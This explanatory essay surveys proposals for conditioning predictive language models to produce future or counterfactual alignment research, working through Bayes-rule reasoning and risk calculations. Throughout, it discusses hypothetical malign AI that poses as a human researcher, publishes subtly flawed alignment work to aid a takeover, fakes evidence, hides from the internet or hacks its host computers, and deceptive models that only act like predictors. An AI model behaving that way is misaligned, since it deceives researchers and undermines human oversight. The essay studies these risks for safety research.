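# Asking predictive models about future and counterfactual worlds

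## What it means to condition a predictor

A large language model is a program trained to predict text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and it can write the rest by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. The opening is usually something ordinary, such as a question or the first half of an e-mail. But people can also write the opening of a document that does not exist yet, such as a research article dated 2050, or of one from a different world, such as a newspaper from a country that outlawed AI research decades ago. In 2022 and 2023, a small group of AI safety researchers developed a proposal for doing this, in the hope that models would produce research that nobody had done.

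*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the simple example of asking a model what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050. The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers post work on making AI systems do what people want. Suppose someone types a post header with the site's name, a title and a date in March 2050, and lets the model continue. The model's training data contain nothing from 2050. It will continue with whatever text most probably follows such a header, and that text could come from quite different documents, such as a real post from 2050, a short story from 2021, an April Fools' joke, or a post that an AI system wrote after people had stopped running the site. The output depends on how the model divides its probability among them.

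A predictor would treat the request this way. A predictor is a model that outputs the text to which it assigns the highest probability, given the text so far, and has no other objective. Real language models may or may not be predictors in this sense.

### From the next token to a whole document

A token is a piece of text, either a short word or part of a longer one. In training, the model receives a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability.

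Predicting text well takes more than knowledge of spelling and grammar. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes an early surprise from a system that the researcher Alec Radford had trained only to predict the next character in customers' reviews. Knowing whether a reviewer is angry or happy helps in guessing the next character, so a good predictor needs some estimate of the mood behind the text. The training had therefore also produced a very good detector of mood, which Radford had not set out to build.

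A model with only this training is called a base model. Companies usually train it further, on sample dialogues and human ratings among other things, until it follows instructions and behaves as an assistant. Most people have used this kind of post-trained model, but the theory is easier to state for base models. Both kinds have a training cutoff, the date after which the training data contain no text, or almost none.

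The step from single tokens to whole documents is a piece of elementary probability. Treutlein (2022), in *Training goals for large language models*, reads the model as one probability distribution over all texts, split up token by token:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and the upright bar means "given". A prompt fixes the first few tokens, and the model supplies the probability of everything after them:

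P(rest | prompt) = P(prompt followed by rest) / P(prompt)

Conditioning on a prompt means discarding every document that does not begin with it, then scaling up the probabilities of the remaining documents until they add up to one. The prompt is a *conditional*, meaning information that the model takes as given. Prompting is the usual way to impose a conditional, though Hubinger and colleagues also count further training as a way to do so.

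Dividing by P(prompt) scales up the probabilities of the documents that match the prompt so that they sum to one, however rare the prompt is. The model therefore always returns something, and its output may not show that the request was far-fetched.

### Weighing explanations against each other

To say which documents survive, and in what proportion, one needs Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use in the form that compares two explanations, A and B, of the same piece of evidence E:

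P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by how much better A accounts for the evidence than B does.

Suppose a woman who has bought a lottery ticket gets an e-mail saying that she has won. Either she has, or a fraudster has her address. Suppose that before the e-mail came, the odds were 1 to 1,000 that she had won rather than that a fraudster had her address. Suppose also that the lottery e-mails half of its winners, while a fraudster with her address would send this particular message one time in twenty. The e-mail is then ten times as likely if she won as if a fraudster has her address (0.5 divided by 0.05). Multiplying the original odds by ten gives odds of 1 to 100 on a win, so she should delete the e-mail even though a win explains it better.

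The same calculation applies to the header dated 2050. The date is evidence that the post is real, because a real post from March 2050 would carry that date and people writing in the 2020s seldom date their work 2050. But the starting odds favour a present-day author, because a model with a 2025 cutoff has trained on many stories and forecasts with future dates and on no documents actually written after the cutoff. Treutlein points out that if the date is only typed into the prompt, a text from 2030 can't be distinguished from one by a present-day author pretending to live in 2030.

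### World, camera and text

Hubinger and colleagues combine these ideas in an example that most of the later argument uses. They take it from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues about a model that predicts the images from a security camera watching a diamond in a vault. The images depend on facts about the vault, the diamond and any nearby thieves, and the model has to estimate these *hidden states* to predict the next image well. Some hidden states, such as the wall on which the camera hangs, never appear in any image but still matter to the prediction because they can affect the camera later.

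Hubinger and colleagues argue that a language model's camera is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write about some events online, a program scrapes the pages, filters remove many of them, and software splits the rest into tokens. The model can't be given as a conditional, or produce as an output, anything that could never have passed through this process. In the vault example, the security camera's pictures arrive in order, but web pages from many years are mixed together, so the date when data collection stopped is itself a hidden state that the model has to estimate.

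Conditioning works in two directions. The model infers which states of the world would most probably have produced the observation in the prompt, a step called *back inference*, and then predicts what text would come next given those states. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate back inference with buried treasure. If we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that it was already in the ground yesterday. The discovery did not cause the treasure to be there, and this difference between learning that something happened and making it happen will be important for requests about altered worlds.

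The hoped-for benefit comes from the forward step. One could condition on a researcher starting a project and then ask for a text describing the outcome a year later. To predict that text well, the model has to account somehow for the year of work in between. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) gives a more dramatic example, a prompt introducing the last public broadcast before an asteroid hits the Earth. A strong enough predictor would account for how society had changed since the news broke, and even for how long before impact the broadcast would have to air if communications were going to fail.

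The same conditional can lead a model to infer quite different worlds depending on the information it already has, so it is hard to choose a conditional that leads to the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on the observation that Evan Hubinger moves out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. A model whose data shows that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer an earthquake, since earthquakes are among the few things it could not have predicted.

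### Why only observations can be given

We can condition a predictive model only on observations, though it would be far more convenient to condition on facts, such as that a diamond is in a vault or that the following text contains a correct solution. If a model is trained on pictures from the vault's camera, we can condition it only on what the camera shows, and a thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens that shows the same picture as before. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of conditional an *observation conditional*, which fixes that a certain text or recording appeared but leaves open why. We can condition on a fact only to the extent that some observation implies it. Even the source of a text is hard to specify this way. Typing "New York Times" above an article is not the same as observing the article on the newspaper's website, because anyone can type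 those words.

A small trial in the same paper shows the gap. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation opened with regret that no single solution existed and went on in generalities, as a paper with that title probably would have. They then put the words "ARC Technical Report" in front, after the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. This time the continuation claimed to have a full solution and began to present it. The added words had made a more earnest document more likely but did not guarantee a correct one, and the experimenters say they could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt or just a paper that claims a lot. These were single samples from a post-trained model, so the trial illustrates the problem but proves little more.

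One response is to add observations that would be hard to explain in any other way. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, starts with an interview in which Alice introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher. Someone who was merely overconfident might say the same, so Jermyn adds 132 theorems with Alice's proofs, which such a person could hardly have written. But whoever writes the prompt has to obtain those proofs, so they can only show that Alice is as capable as the best humans. To go further, he adds a report that she solved 47 open problems and that three proof-checking programs and seven well-regarded researchers confirmed her solutions.

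The problem returns here because the person writing the prompt no longer has the proofs, only a report that others checked them. Jermyn notes that an AI that had taken over that world could have arranged for the same report to appear. He proposes asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them ourselves.

### How literally to take the picture

Hubinger and colleagues represent the predictor as a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability given its causes. When a reader of the online version doubted that a language model contains one, a coauthor replied that he did not expect it to. He called the Bayes net and the back inference "just conceptual handles" for thinking about how a predictor might behave.

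The picture is idealised in other ways too. It assumes that the model is a predictor, though the paper lists many alternatives, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and a deceptive agent that only acts like a predictor. It also assumes that the model optimises each prediction separately, without distorting early outputs to make later ones easier, and that almost any camera is available, even one pointed at a researcher's desk. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 were well described as predictors, but they were less sure about models trained on human ratings. They also don't expect a model to simulate the whole world. Tracking distant events improves next-token prediction very little, so a model would presumably represent a writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and the rest roughly.

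A commenter on Jermyn's post went further and asked why the model should simulate anything. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for finding the shapes of proteins, predicts the shape directly, without following the protein as it folds. This objection seems right, and it weakens the hopes for conditioning more than the worries about it. A model can produce a hoax after a header dated 2050 just by rating a hoax as likely text there, which any decent statistical model of writing can do. To produce the real research of 2050, it would have to work out the results of 25 years of thinking, whether by simulation or by some shortcut.

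### Why anyone wanted research from a predictor

IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* defines alignment, for language models, as the effort to bring a model's outputs into line with human values in a way that benefits users, developers and society. The people behind this proposal wanted more alignment research, sooner. They worried chiefly about systems more capable than any human, and about whether the alignment problem would be solved before someone built one. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a September 2022 post, lists running out of time among the dangers that the approach could reduce.

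The idea predates the language models that made it look practical. *Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls how writers of the 2010s sorted imagined AIs into agents, which pursue a goal unsupervised; genies, which carry out orders; and oracles, which only answer questions. A 2019 contest offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions of one main type asked the oracle what humans would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. *A trick for Safer GPT-N*, a post about a future OpenAI GPT model, suggests in passing using the model to predict future AI safety papers.

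In 2022 several people developed this into a plan at about the same time. Jose credits the strategy to Janus, the pseudonymous writer who argued that GPT was not an agent, a genie or an oracle, while Treutlein credits his main idea to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Jermyn's post answered a question from Hubinger about how to tell whether a simulated researcher was deceiving her readers. Jermyn's July follow-up, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), proposes asking for the Alignment Forum as it will be in five years. The long paper by Hubinger, Jermyn and three others followed in January 2023.

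Predictors attracted researchers because they might be powerful without having goals. A goal-driven optimiser asked for a great many paperclips may look for the most effective way to get them. Jose observes that a predictor given the same request describes somebody going to a shop and buying a lot of paperclips, because it ranks outcomes by how likely they are. Treutlein says the approach rests on the assumption that it should be easier to train a model to match a body of text than to pursue human values. By 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were calling careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of a language model.

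Some would ask a predictor for research from a few years in the future, when people have had more time to think. Others would ask for research from an altered present or past in which, for example, governments halted AI development early and human researchers could take their time. Sceptics expect little from either request, because a predictor outputs what is likely under its model of the world, and if success was unlikely to begin with, a prompt does not change that.

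## The case for asking about the future

Adam Jermyn made the fullest case for near-future requests in July 2022, in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*. He had earlier imagined asking for a world with a strict ban on machine learning, in which researchers study alignment for thousands of years, and he still thought this could work with a perfect predictor. But real models won't be perfect, and he worried that they would predict poorly when given a past that contradicts their training data. For example, given observations that should have prevented the industrial revolution, a model might still predict factories and then airplanes, because its training data are full of airplanes.

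Jermyn therefore restricted himself to conditionals about events after the training data end. Nothing in the data contradicts a claim about next year, so the model can continue from known history without revising any of it. In a comment on *Training goals for large language models*, he describes the kind of training he had in mind, in which a model learns to predict tomorrow's newspaper from today's, with time stamps showing how many hours separate them. Asking such a model for later text gives it the same kind of task it was trained on.

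Jermyn's main fear was that a request might lead the model to predict text by a *malign AI*, a capable AI system whose aims conflict with ours and which may write to mislead its readers. Such a system could pose as a human researcher and publish alignment work with a subtle flaw, and anyone who built on that work would be helping it take over. Jermyn thought a request could lead to text by a malign AI if its *horizon* was too long. The horizon is the time between the date the model takes as the present and the date of the requested text. A long horizon is risky because a malign AI may well exist in, say, fifty years. A request could also go wrong by demanding something very unlikely, such as a perfect solution to alignment next year, because a malign AI would then be one of the better explanations for the text.

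### Generate, Direct and Ask

Jermyn's simplest request, which he calls Generate, is for a copy of the Alignment Forum as it will be in five years. If the prediction is good, researchers gain a five-year lead. If they think five years is too risky, they can ask for a copy from a nearer date.

This request assumes only that the Forum will still be online and that people will still post there, which was likely anyway. By Bayes' rule, an observation that was likely under every explanation hardly changes the odds between them, so this assumption hardly changes the probability the model assigns to a malign AI being behind the posts. There is still the ordinary chance that such an AI appears within five years and writes some of them, but a shorter horizon reduces that chance.

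Direct adds to this the mild condition that researchers spend more time on the parts of the problem that the person asking thinks most important. Research fields change direction often, so Jermyn expects the condition to make the scenario only slightly less plausible and perhaps to speed up progress a good deal. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, which James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger wrote two months later, describes how someone might impose such a condition. The person would write the press statements, news articles and research papers that would exist in the world they want, put these at the start of the prompt, and end with a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030". Lucassen and Hubinger advise using the broadest condition that works, since every added detail makes the scenario less likely.

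Ask has the predicted researchers work for five years and then write a post about what they wish they had done instead. Jermyn rates this above directing the research. Readers might disagree with the post, but they would learn where different research plans run into trouble without pursuing them. They would also know the plans it criticised, which should make the post easier to judge than a finished solution.

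Hubinger and colleagues also suggest asking the model for research on how to condition predictors. People are more likely to make progress on this than to solve alignment outright, so a good result is less suspicious. The model might predict that researchers never find a safe method, and it would be bad for a careful laboratory to learn this only after using up its lead to build the model. The more progress people make on this research now, the more likely the model is to predict that they succeed.

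Jermyn himself points out a weakness in the claim that these requests need no strange condition. Researchers five years from now will probably be querying predictive models too. To predict their posts, a model has to predict the outputs of models like itself, and it may make a prediction that comes true only because it was made. Jermyn considers this very dangerous, because the model would then be steering events towards whatever is easiest to predict. He would like to exclude such futures, but it is very unlikely that researchers would have these models and never use them, and one explanation if they did is that a malign AI is managing events. He found no fully satisfying solution. He sees no such problem when people in our world read one answer and use it to write the next question.

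### Results that become ordinary with time

Hubinger and colleagues give a different reason to prefer asking about the future. A model asked about the present can output only what somebody might plausibly have written by now. It may be able to do a task that nobody alive can do, but a request about today won't bring that ability out.

Telling a model that an unlikely breakthrough has already happened makes things worse, because the breakthrough then needs an unlikely explanation. A correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a journal from 1900 would need an extraordinary explanation, whereas Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof came out of a known line of work. Hubinger and colleagues reason about alignment in the same way. People are very unlikely to publish a full solution today, so a model told that they had would have to give weight to very odd explanations, such as a malign AI deceiving everyone.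 If the same solution appeared decades from now, it might just be the result of ordinary research in the meantime.

They note that the contrast may be less sharp because a model given evidence of remarkably good research in the present might infer that the whole field is further along. It would then need a less odd explanation for the research. They remain agnostic about whether it is better to ask for the future or an altered present.

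Their argument also conflicts with Jermyn's. A hard result is less surprising when there is more time to produce it, which favours a long horizon, but the fear of malign AI favours a short one. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge the conflict when they warn that a full solution within a short time would itself be evidence against human authorship. The two arguments are most compatible for modest requests, where a few years are enough to make the result unsurprising.

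In *Training goals for large language models*, Treutlein considers a much bolder request. The model would output the textbook on solving the alignment problem that an expert would write a hundred years from now, if people had solved it by then. He thinks this might be less safe than other approaches, but also faster if the model is powerful enough and can be made to predict as though the problem will have been solved.

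Treutlein's main reason is that an unlikely condition rules out most possible worlds, so small errors in the model's beliefs matter more. Suppose only one world in a thousand meets the condition, and the model wrongly gives a probability of one in ten thousand to dangerous worlds that also meet it. That error is negligible until the model is conditioned, when those worlds come to make up about a tenth of what it might output. Treutlein also doubts that the textbook would help, because the condition favours worlds in which alignment turned out to be easy. Such a book would not describe our world if alignment is hard here, and people would hardly need it if alignment is easy.

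He is more comfortable with requests close to the training data. He writes that there seems to be a sensible range of guesses about what a new blog post by Paul Christiano would look like, possibly even one from five years in the future. In practice, he would have the model draft new research, criticise or summarise existing posts, and expand outlines, and then train it on the resulting research.

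### Many requests at once

A single prediction of the Forum in five years shows only one way that research might go, so Jermyn would run Generate, Direct and Ask many times in parallel, directing some runs towards particular questions and using the results to decide what to ask next. This resembles *factored cognition*, a family of methods that split a large question into small ones for separate people or models to answer. Hubinger and colleagues would also give parts of the alignment problem to separate runs, each with a short horizon. The people asking do not have to work out the whole division themselves, since they can also condition on someone having found a promising one.

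*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* contains a formula that shows when dividing pays. Lucassen and Hubinger assume the worst about a malign AI, namely that it would bring about any condition we might set. Let n be the probability that the model describes a world without a malign AI when given no special condition, and let x be the probability that people in such a world would meet the condition by themselves. Then

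P(no malign AI | condition) = n·x / (n·x + 1 − n)

Suppose n is 0.9 and a solution has two independent halves, each of which people have a one in ten chance of finding in the time allowed. A single request for both halves produces a run without a malign AI only 8% of the time. If each half is requested separately, both runs are free of malign AI 22% of the time. The single request is safer for easy problems. If people have a nine in ten chance of finding each half, it avoids a malign AI 88% of the time, compared with 79% for the two separate requests, because every extra run is another chance to draw a malign AI.

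That last effect limits how many runs anyone can afford. As Hubinger and colleagues put it, if each run has probability p of sampling a malign AI, independently of the others, then people can expect to make only about 1/p runs before one of them does. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000. The average wait for the first bad run is then 1,000 runs, but bad luck can come much sooner. The chance of at least one bad run in N is

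1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which passes one half at 693 runs. Someone who wants to keep the total risk below 1% can make only ten.

The calculation changes if the same unknown fact determines the outcome of every run. Suppose we don't know whether malign AIs will be writing on the Forum in five years, but the model has confidently inferred the answer from its training data. Then either every run contains a malign AI's text or none does. If we think the bad case has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the total risk is 1 in 1,000 whether we do one run or a million.

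Real cases would probably fall somewhere between these two. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model's beliefs are of a kind that makes one run in ten dangerously bad, and a 99% chance that no run is ever bad. A single run again has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. The table shows how the three cases diverge.

| Number of runs | Every run independent | All runs bad or none | 1% chance that a tenth are bad |
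|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The runs are always independent draws from the model's probability distribution. They look linked to us because we are unsure what that distribution is, and *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* concludes that the link is strongest when the model has much more information than we do. A malign AI could weaken the link by keeping signs of itself off the internet, so that the model gives its existence an intermediate probability. The model's average estimate would stay the same, but the runs would differ from one another, and many of them together would be more dangerous. The post leaves open how well such an AI could hide, and the value of running requests in parallel depends heavily on the answer.

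Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking several similar runs the same question and taking the majority answer, so that one bad run would usually be outvoted. But this protects people only if a bad run does no harm before the vote, and a malign AI's predicted output might include an attempt to hack the computers the model runs on.

Whether this risk is worth taking depends on how much a lead would help. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger offer a toy forecast in which a solution to alignment is 35 years away on average and the AI that makes it necessary is 25 years away, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, the solution arrives first about 8% of the time. A five-year lead raises this to 24%, and a ten-year lead raises it to 50%. The post assumes that a single sample from a malign AI is fatal, but such a sample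 changes the outcome only in futures that would otherwise have gone well. On these figures, the five-year lead is worth having as long as the chance of a malign sample is below about two in three.

This count is generous because it treats five years of predicted posts as equal to five years of research. Lucassen and Hubinger warn that a predicted world provides only text. The skills its researchers gained but never wrote down, the people they trained, and the policies they won are all lost.

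### Broad problems and deep ones

A hundred runs of five years each contain five hundred years of predicted research, but nobody in any run has more than five years of new work to build on. Jermyn expects his requests to do well if alignment is broad, meaning it splits into many parts that people can study separately. He concedes that it may be deep, with each advance depending on the one before, and he thinks such a long sequence of work is much harder to get out of a model. A longer horizon increases the risk of malign AI, and so does giving one run's results to the researchers in the next, because years of research that appear overnight look like the work of a powerful AI.

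Jermyn's remaining option is to make the future safer for longer. He suggests conditioning on the United States banning the export of designs for machine learning chips. This condition is fairly mild, since the country has often adopted protectionist policies, and the ban would set chip production back by a few years while new factories were built. One could then use that time to look for a larger change, such as the rise of a religion that sees dignity only in the fruits of human work and draws people away from AI research. Jermyn puts the larger change second because sweeping changes in human values are so unlikely that a malign AI would be a natural explanation for them, unless earlier conditions had already made such an AI very improbable. He would move gradually, perhaps one month at a time.

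A commenter doubted that a model able to follow an altered history for a thousand years would exist before AI became dangerous. Jermyn replied that he was not confident either way, though he thought longer histories might mostly require more computing power.

Hubinger and colleagues ask for less depth, aiming at tasks that a group of highly capable people could finish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They admit that the method stops working above that level. They hope that the first models powerful enough to transform society will have no abilities beyond it, and that people can use those models to align the more capable ones that follow.

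## The case for asking about an altered present or past

A deep problem may need centuries of sequential research, but the further ahead people ask a model to predict, the more likely it is to predict text written by a malign AI. They could instead ask for the research that people eventually wrote in a history where capable AI never arrived, or arrived very late. This world might share today's date and differ from ours in some stated way, which makes it a counterfactual present. Or it might have split off from ours decades ago and continued for thousands of years.

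A world without AI would remove two dangers. It contains no malign AI that could write the research, and no predictors, so the model doesn't have to predict the outputs of models like itself, which is where Jermyn saw a risk of predictions that come true only because a model made them. Hubinger and colleagues looked for a less drastic way to avoid the second danger, such as a world in which people build a predictor but ignore its output. They doubt that this is enough, because other models in that world might still be predicting our model, and people might act on those models' outputs. They conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI.

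The altered world doesn't have to be one that anyone would want to live in. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* points out that the predicted researchers only have to write a solution down, because people in our world can then carry it out. A plan that solves alignment in theory but destroys every chance of using the solution would be a very good condition to give the model, even though it would be terrible in reality.

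### Patient Research

Jermyn's first post on the subject, *Conditioning Generative Models*, contains the boldest request of this kind, which he calls Patient Research. The prompt describes a history that splits from ours in 2000, when humanity agrees to ban research that makes machine learning more capable. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances. A desktop processor sold in 2000 had tens of millions, so this rule would have covered nearly every computer then in use. Software that performs optimisation is overseen as strictly as airplane software, and computers run only programs that inspectors have examined and signed. Humanity also starts spending 2% of GDP on the alignment problem.

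These arrangements last for 2,000 years. Some people break the ban, but none of their systems reaches human-level ability in any area covered by a stated set of tests. Jermyn presumably included the violations because 2,000 years of perfect obedience would be hard to believe. In the year 4000, researchers claim to have solved alignment and produce a textbook with proofs that its methods work. Over the next hundred years, people build proof-checking programs under strict supervision and use them to verify the book. Independent researchers also read it and confirm it as best they can. The prompt then introduces the contents of the textbook, and the model continues from there.

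Jermyn accepts that this world is improbable, because nobody knows how to describe a probable world in such detail. He doesn't assume that solving alignment is itself improbable. He also sees that 2,000 years or 2% of GDP might not be enough. The most probable histories matching the prompt would then be ones in which somebody built an advanced AI anyway, or in which the researchers were confused. He would therefore sample several textbooks from slightly different histories, varying the dates, resources and restrictions. He would then compare them and check their proofs with programs built in our world.

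These checks would probably catch the mistakes of confused researchers more reliably than the sabotage of a malign AI, which could put the same subtle flaw into every textbook. Hubinger and colleagues also expect little from machine-checked proofs, because people can formally verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI. In this case, someone would first have to define an aligned AI mathematically, and a correct proof would pass every check even if that definition were wrong.

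A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* raised another problem. The people in this history are versions of us, so they will probably want to run predictive models too, and forbidding this may lead to strange behaviour. Jermyn guessed that such a world would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers, which would look odd but need not stop anyone from solving alignment. Another commenter feared that a model would assign a higher probability to a hidden AI than to that religion. Jermyn replied that the model's probabilities come from an enormous amount of data about the real world, and asked why that data should make a hidden AI more likely than people happening to do something weird.

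### Events that would delay AI

Much less drastic changes would also slow AI down. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a diplomatic breakdown that damages supply chains, a large rise in the price of computing power, a catastrophic solar flare, or an "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dry up. The event should slow AI substantially, and the model should not assign it too low a probability. An earthquake in Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, seems to meet both conditions. The ban on exporting chip designs that Jermyn proposed would have a similar effect, because companies design most machine learning chips in the United States and have them made abroad, so the ban would keep the designs from reaching the factories.

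An agreed pause in AI development belongs on the same list, and Jermyn's ban of 2000 is an extreme version of it. A pause affects AI more directly than an earthquake does, but a model prompted with a pause may infer that something alarming about AI led to it. An earthquake doesn't raise this problem because its causes are unrelated to AI.

The most extreme of the milder conditions is an all-out nuclear war that sets civilisation back a long way but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue their work. Hubinger and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that nuclear war is not that unlikely. People in our world could use the survivors' results even if the survivors themselves could not.

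The important factor, though, is the probability the model assigns to the war. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that has learned enough about international politics to assign an extremely low probability to a major nuclear war. Such a model might assign a higher probability to a malign AI having faked the evidence of a war. Before asking about a future war, people could ask the model how probable that war is. Getting such an estimate would be much harder for a war in an altered present, presumably because the model already has evidence that no such war took place.

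People with worse aims could use the same conditions. A government might ask for weapon designs from a world where global war had prevented advanced AI. Terrorists might ask about a world where a pandemic had prevented it, and then build the virus.

Most of these events would delay AI by years or perhaps decades. People rebuild factories, and investors return after an AI winter. If alignment needs a thousand years of research, something else has to keep AI from being built for the rest of that time.

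### Why the delay has to come first

Jermyn's answer is the religion that prizes human work, whose followers might explore space in person instead of researching AI. He would add this condition only after one that delays AI, and would then ask for thousands of years of alignment research.

The order of events in the predicted history matters because the model has to account for how the religion arose, and a malign AI can be the explanation only if it could have existed by then. If two conditions are fixed, the order in which someone types them doesn't change a perfect predictor's answer.

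The formula from the previous section shows how much this matters. Suppose people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of founding such a religion and making it dominant by themselves. Suppose also that a malign AI would certainly bring it about. If the model gives a malign AI a 5% chance of existing during those years, then the probability that the requested world has no malign AI is

0.95 × 0.001 / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 2%

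If an earlier delay reduces that 5% to 1 in 100,000, the same calculation gives 99%. So the delay has to make malign AI far less likely than the religion. The 1 in 100,000 also has to include the chance that a malign AI already exists and arranged the delay, and that chance limits how unlikely a condition can safely be.

A chip ban lasting until new factories open would hardly reduce the chance that far. Jermyn calls the plan tricky and suggests using the model to search, in small steps, for a likely route away from AI that involves only humans.

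### More research, and safer AI if it comes

A conditional can give researchers more time by delaying AI, or it can make them more numerous or better organised. The main example in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* is a world where everyone suddenly agrees that alignment is extremely important and that they should all work on it.

Lucassen and Hubinger worry that a very capable model might recognise the invented news reports and papers in such a prompt as fakes, however carefully people make them. Documents also leave out much that one might want to specify, such as the state of mind of particular world leaders. They leave open whether someone could train a model to accept statements from an "omniscient narrator", which would let people stipulate facts directly. They also suggest that someone in the predicted world could write an instruction manual for the policy work that succeeded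 there, so that people here could use it and keep some of the value of that success.

Even a much smaller change may be useful. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that imitates a single researcher and can be told that she slept well and is in a good mood. People do much better work on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of someone's best days could help a great deal with suggesting research directions, designing experiments and criticising arguments. A model should treat this altered present as plausible, since any one such day is ordinary.

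Another option is to allow AI in the predicted world and try to make that AI safe. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on all the major laboratories adopting a method that seems safer than the alternatives. One candidate is imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of that model. Another is whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer.

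Hubinger and colleagues argue that someone who knows a safe method can still gain from asking a model about a world that uses it, because that world can have advantages ours lacks, such as closer coordination between developers, better tools for seeing what goes on inside a model, and more testing by people who try to make it misbehave. One could also condition on developers announcing that a technique works, without describing it in detail. If the model gives the technique some chance of working, the announcement should make success more likely in its predictions. But if the model gives it no chance, the predictions would have to attribute the announcement to a mistake or manipulation.

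They don't think this can be the main approach without a really good idea of how to align powerful AI, which they didn't think anyone had. They find it more useful as a backstop. A prompt that tries to exclude AI altogether can add that, if people did build an AI anyway, most experts would favour a particular, relatively safe method. Then, if the exclusion fails and the model predicts text written by an AI, that AI is more likely to have aims compatible with ours. This could help most when a model predicts another predictor, which is predicting a third, and so on until the chain reaches an AI with its own goals.

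### Predicting the past

All these requests become riskier as the model assigns a higher probability to a malign AI already existing. That probability may be high by the time a model is good enough to predict long histories, if only because the model lacks information about what is happening inside other AI laboratories. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider asking only about the past, when such an AI was much less likely to exist.

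The gain could be large. Suppose a model gives a malign AI a 1% chance of existing today but a 1 in 100,000 chance of having existed in 2015. Suppose also that people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting the condition by themselves, while a malign AI would certainly meet it. The model would then predict a world free of malign AI 9% of the time when asked about today and 99% of the time when asked about 2015. Predictions about the past also can't change what they describe, as long as the model knows it isn't in the past.

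One way to predict the past is to train a model only on older text and ask about the years between its last training document and the present. If the text stops in 2015, a made-up event in 2016 contradicts nothing in the training data. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests choosing such events using what we have learned since. Suppose researchers followed a plan from 2030 to 2035 that failed, and by 2035 they can see that another plan, which they passed over more or less by accident, would have worked. They could train a model on text up to 2030 and condition on researchers having chosen the better plan. This condition is still somewhat unlikely, because people in 2030 lacked that insight, but hindsight helps in finding conditions that achieve a lot without being very improbable.

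But leaving out recent text gives the model less data to learn from, and the method gives access only to the years between the cutoff and the present, far short of 2,000 years of patient research. Moving the cutoff back to before the internet would lengthen that period, but Jermyn thinks it would probably leave too little text to train a useful model. Hubinger and colleagues propose collecting a dataset now that is large and varied enough to still train good models many years later. Lucassen and Hubinger leave open how far back the altered history should begin, since an earlier start makes malign AI less likely but also makes the predictions less accurate.

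The alternative is to train the model on everything and then give it a prompt in which the past was different. This allows far more conditions, including histories that run for a very long time without AI. Hubinger and colleagues call this approach very promising if models generalise well enough to do it. They give the example of prompting a model trained on data up to 2022 with a nuclear war in 2020. The model might predict what would have followed, which is what the person asking wants. But because its training data shows that no such war took place, it might instead treat the prompt as fiction, or as a sign that a malign AI has tampered with the record of the past.

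Removing everything from the training data that contradicts the invented war might help, because the condition would then be part of the data itself. But the model might learn that somebody had filtered its data and start predicting what the filter lets through. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* mentions the related idea of removing text that leads a model to expect a malign AI. Both kinds of filtering make the model less capable, and the research it produces may no longer be good enough to help.

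Choosing different training text can't hide from a model the fact that somebody built it. The model might infer a good deal about the world that produced it from its size, its design and its training data. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a model would treat its own existence as fixed and predict that every altered history leads to it. Even if a prompt described a world without advanced AI, the model would predict that people there go on to build it. Ending the prediction before the date when people actually built the model doesn't fully prevent this, because they might have built it sooner in a different history. Hubinger and colleagues think the result might be tolerable if the model's predictions came true only in those other worlds, but they would still worry about predictions that could come true in many worlds, including ours.

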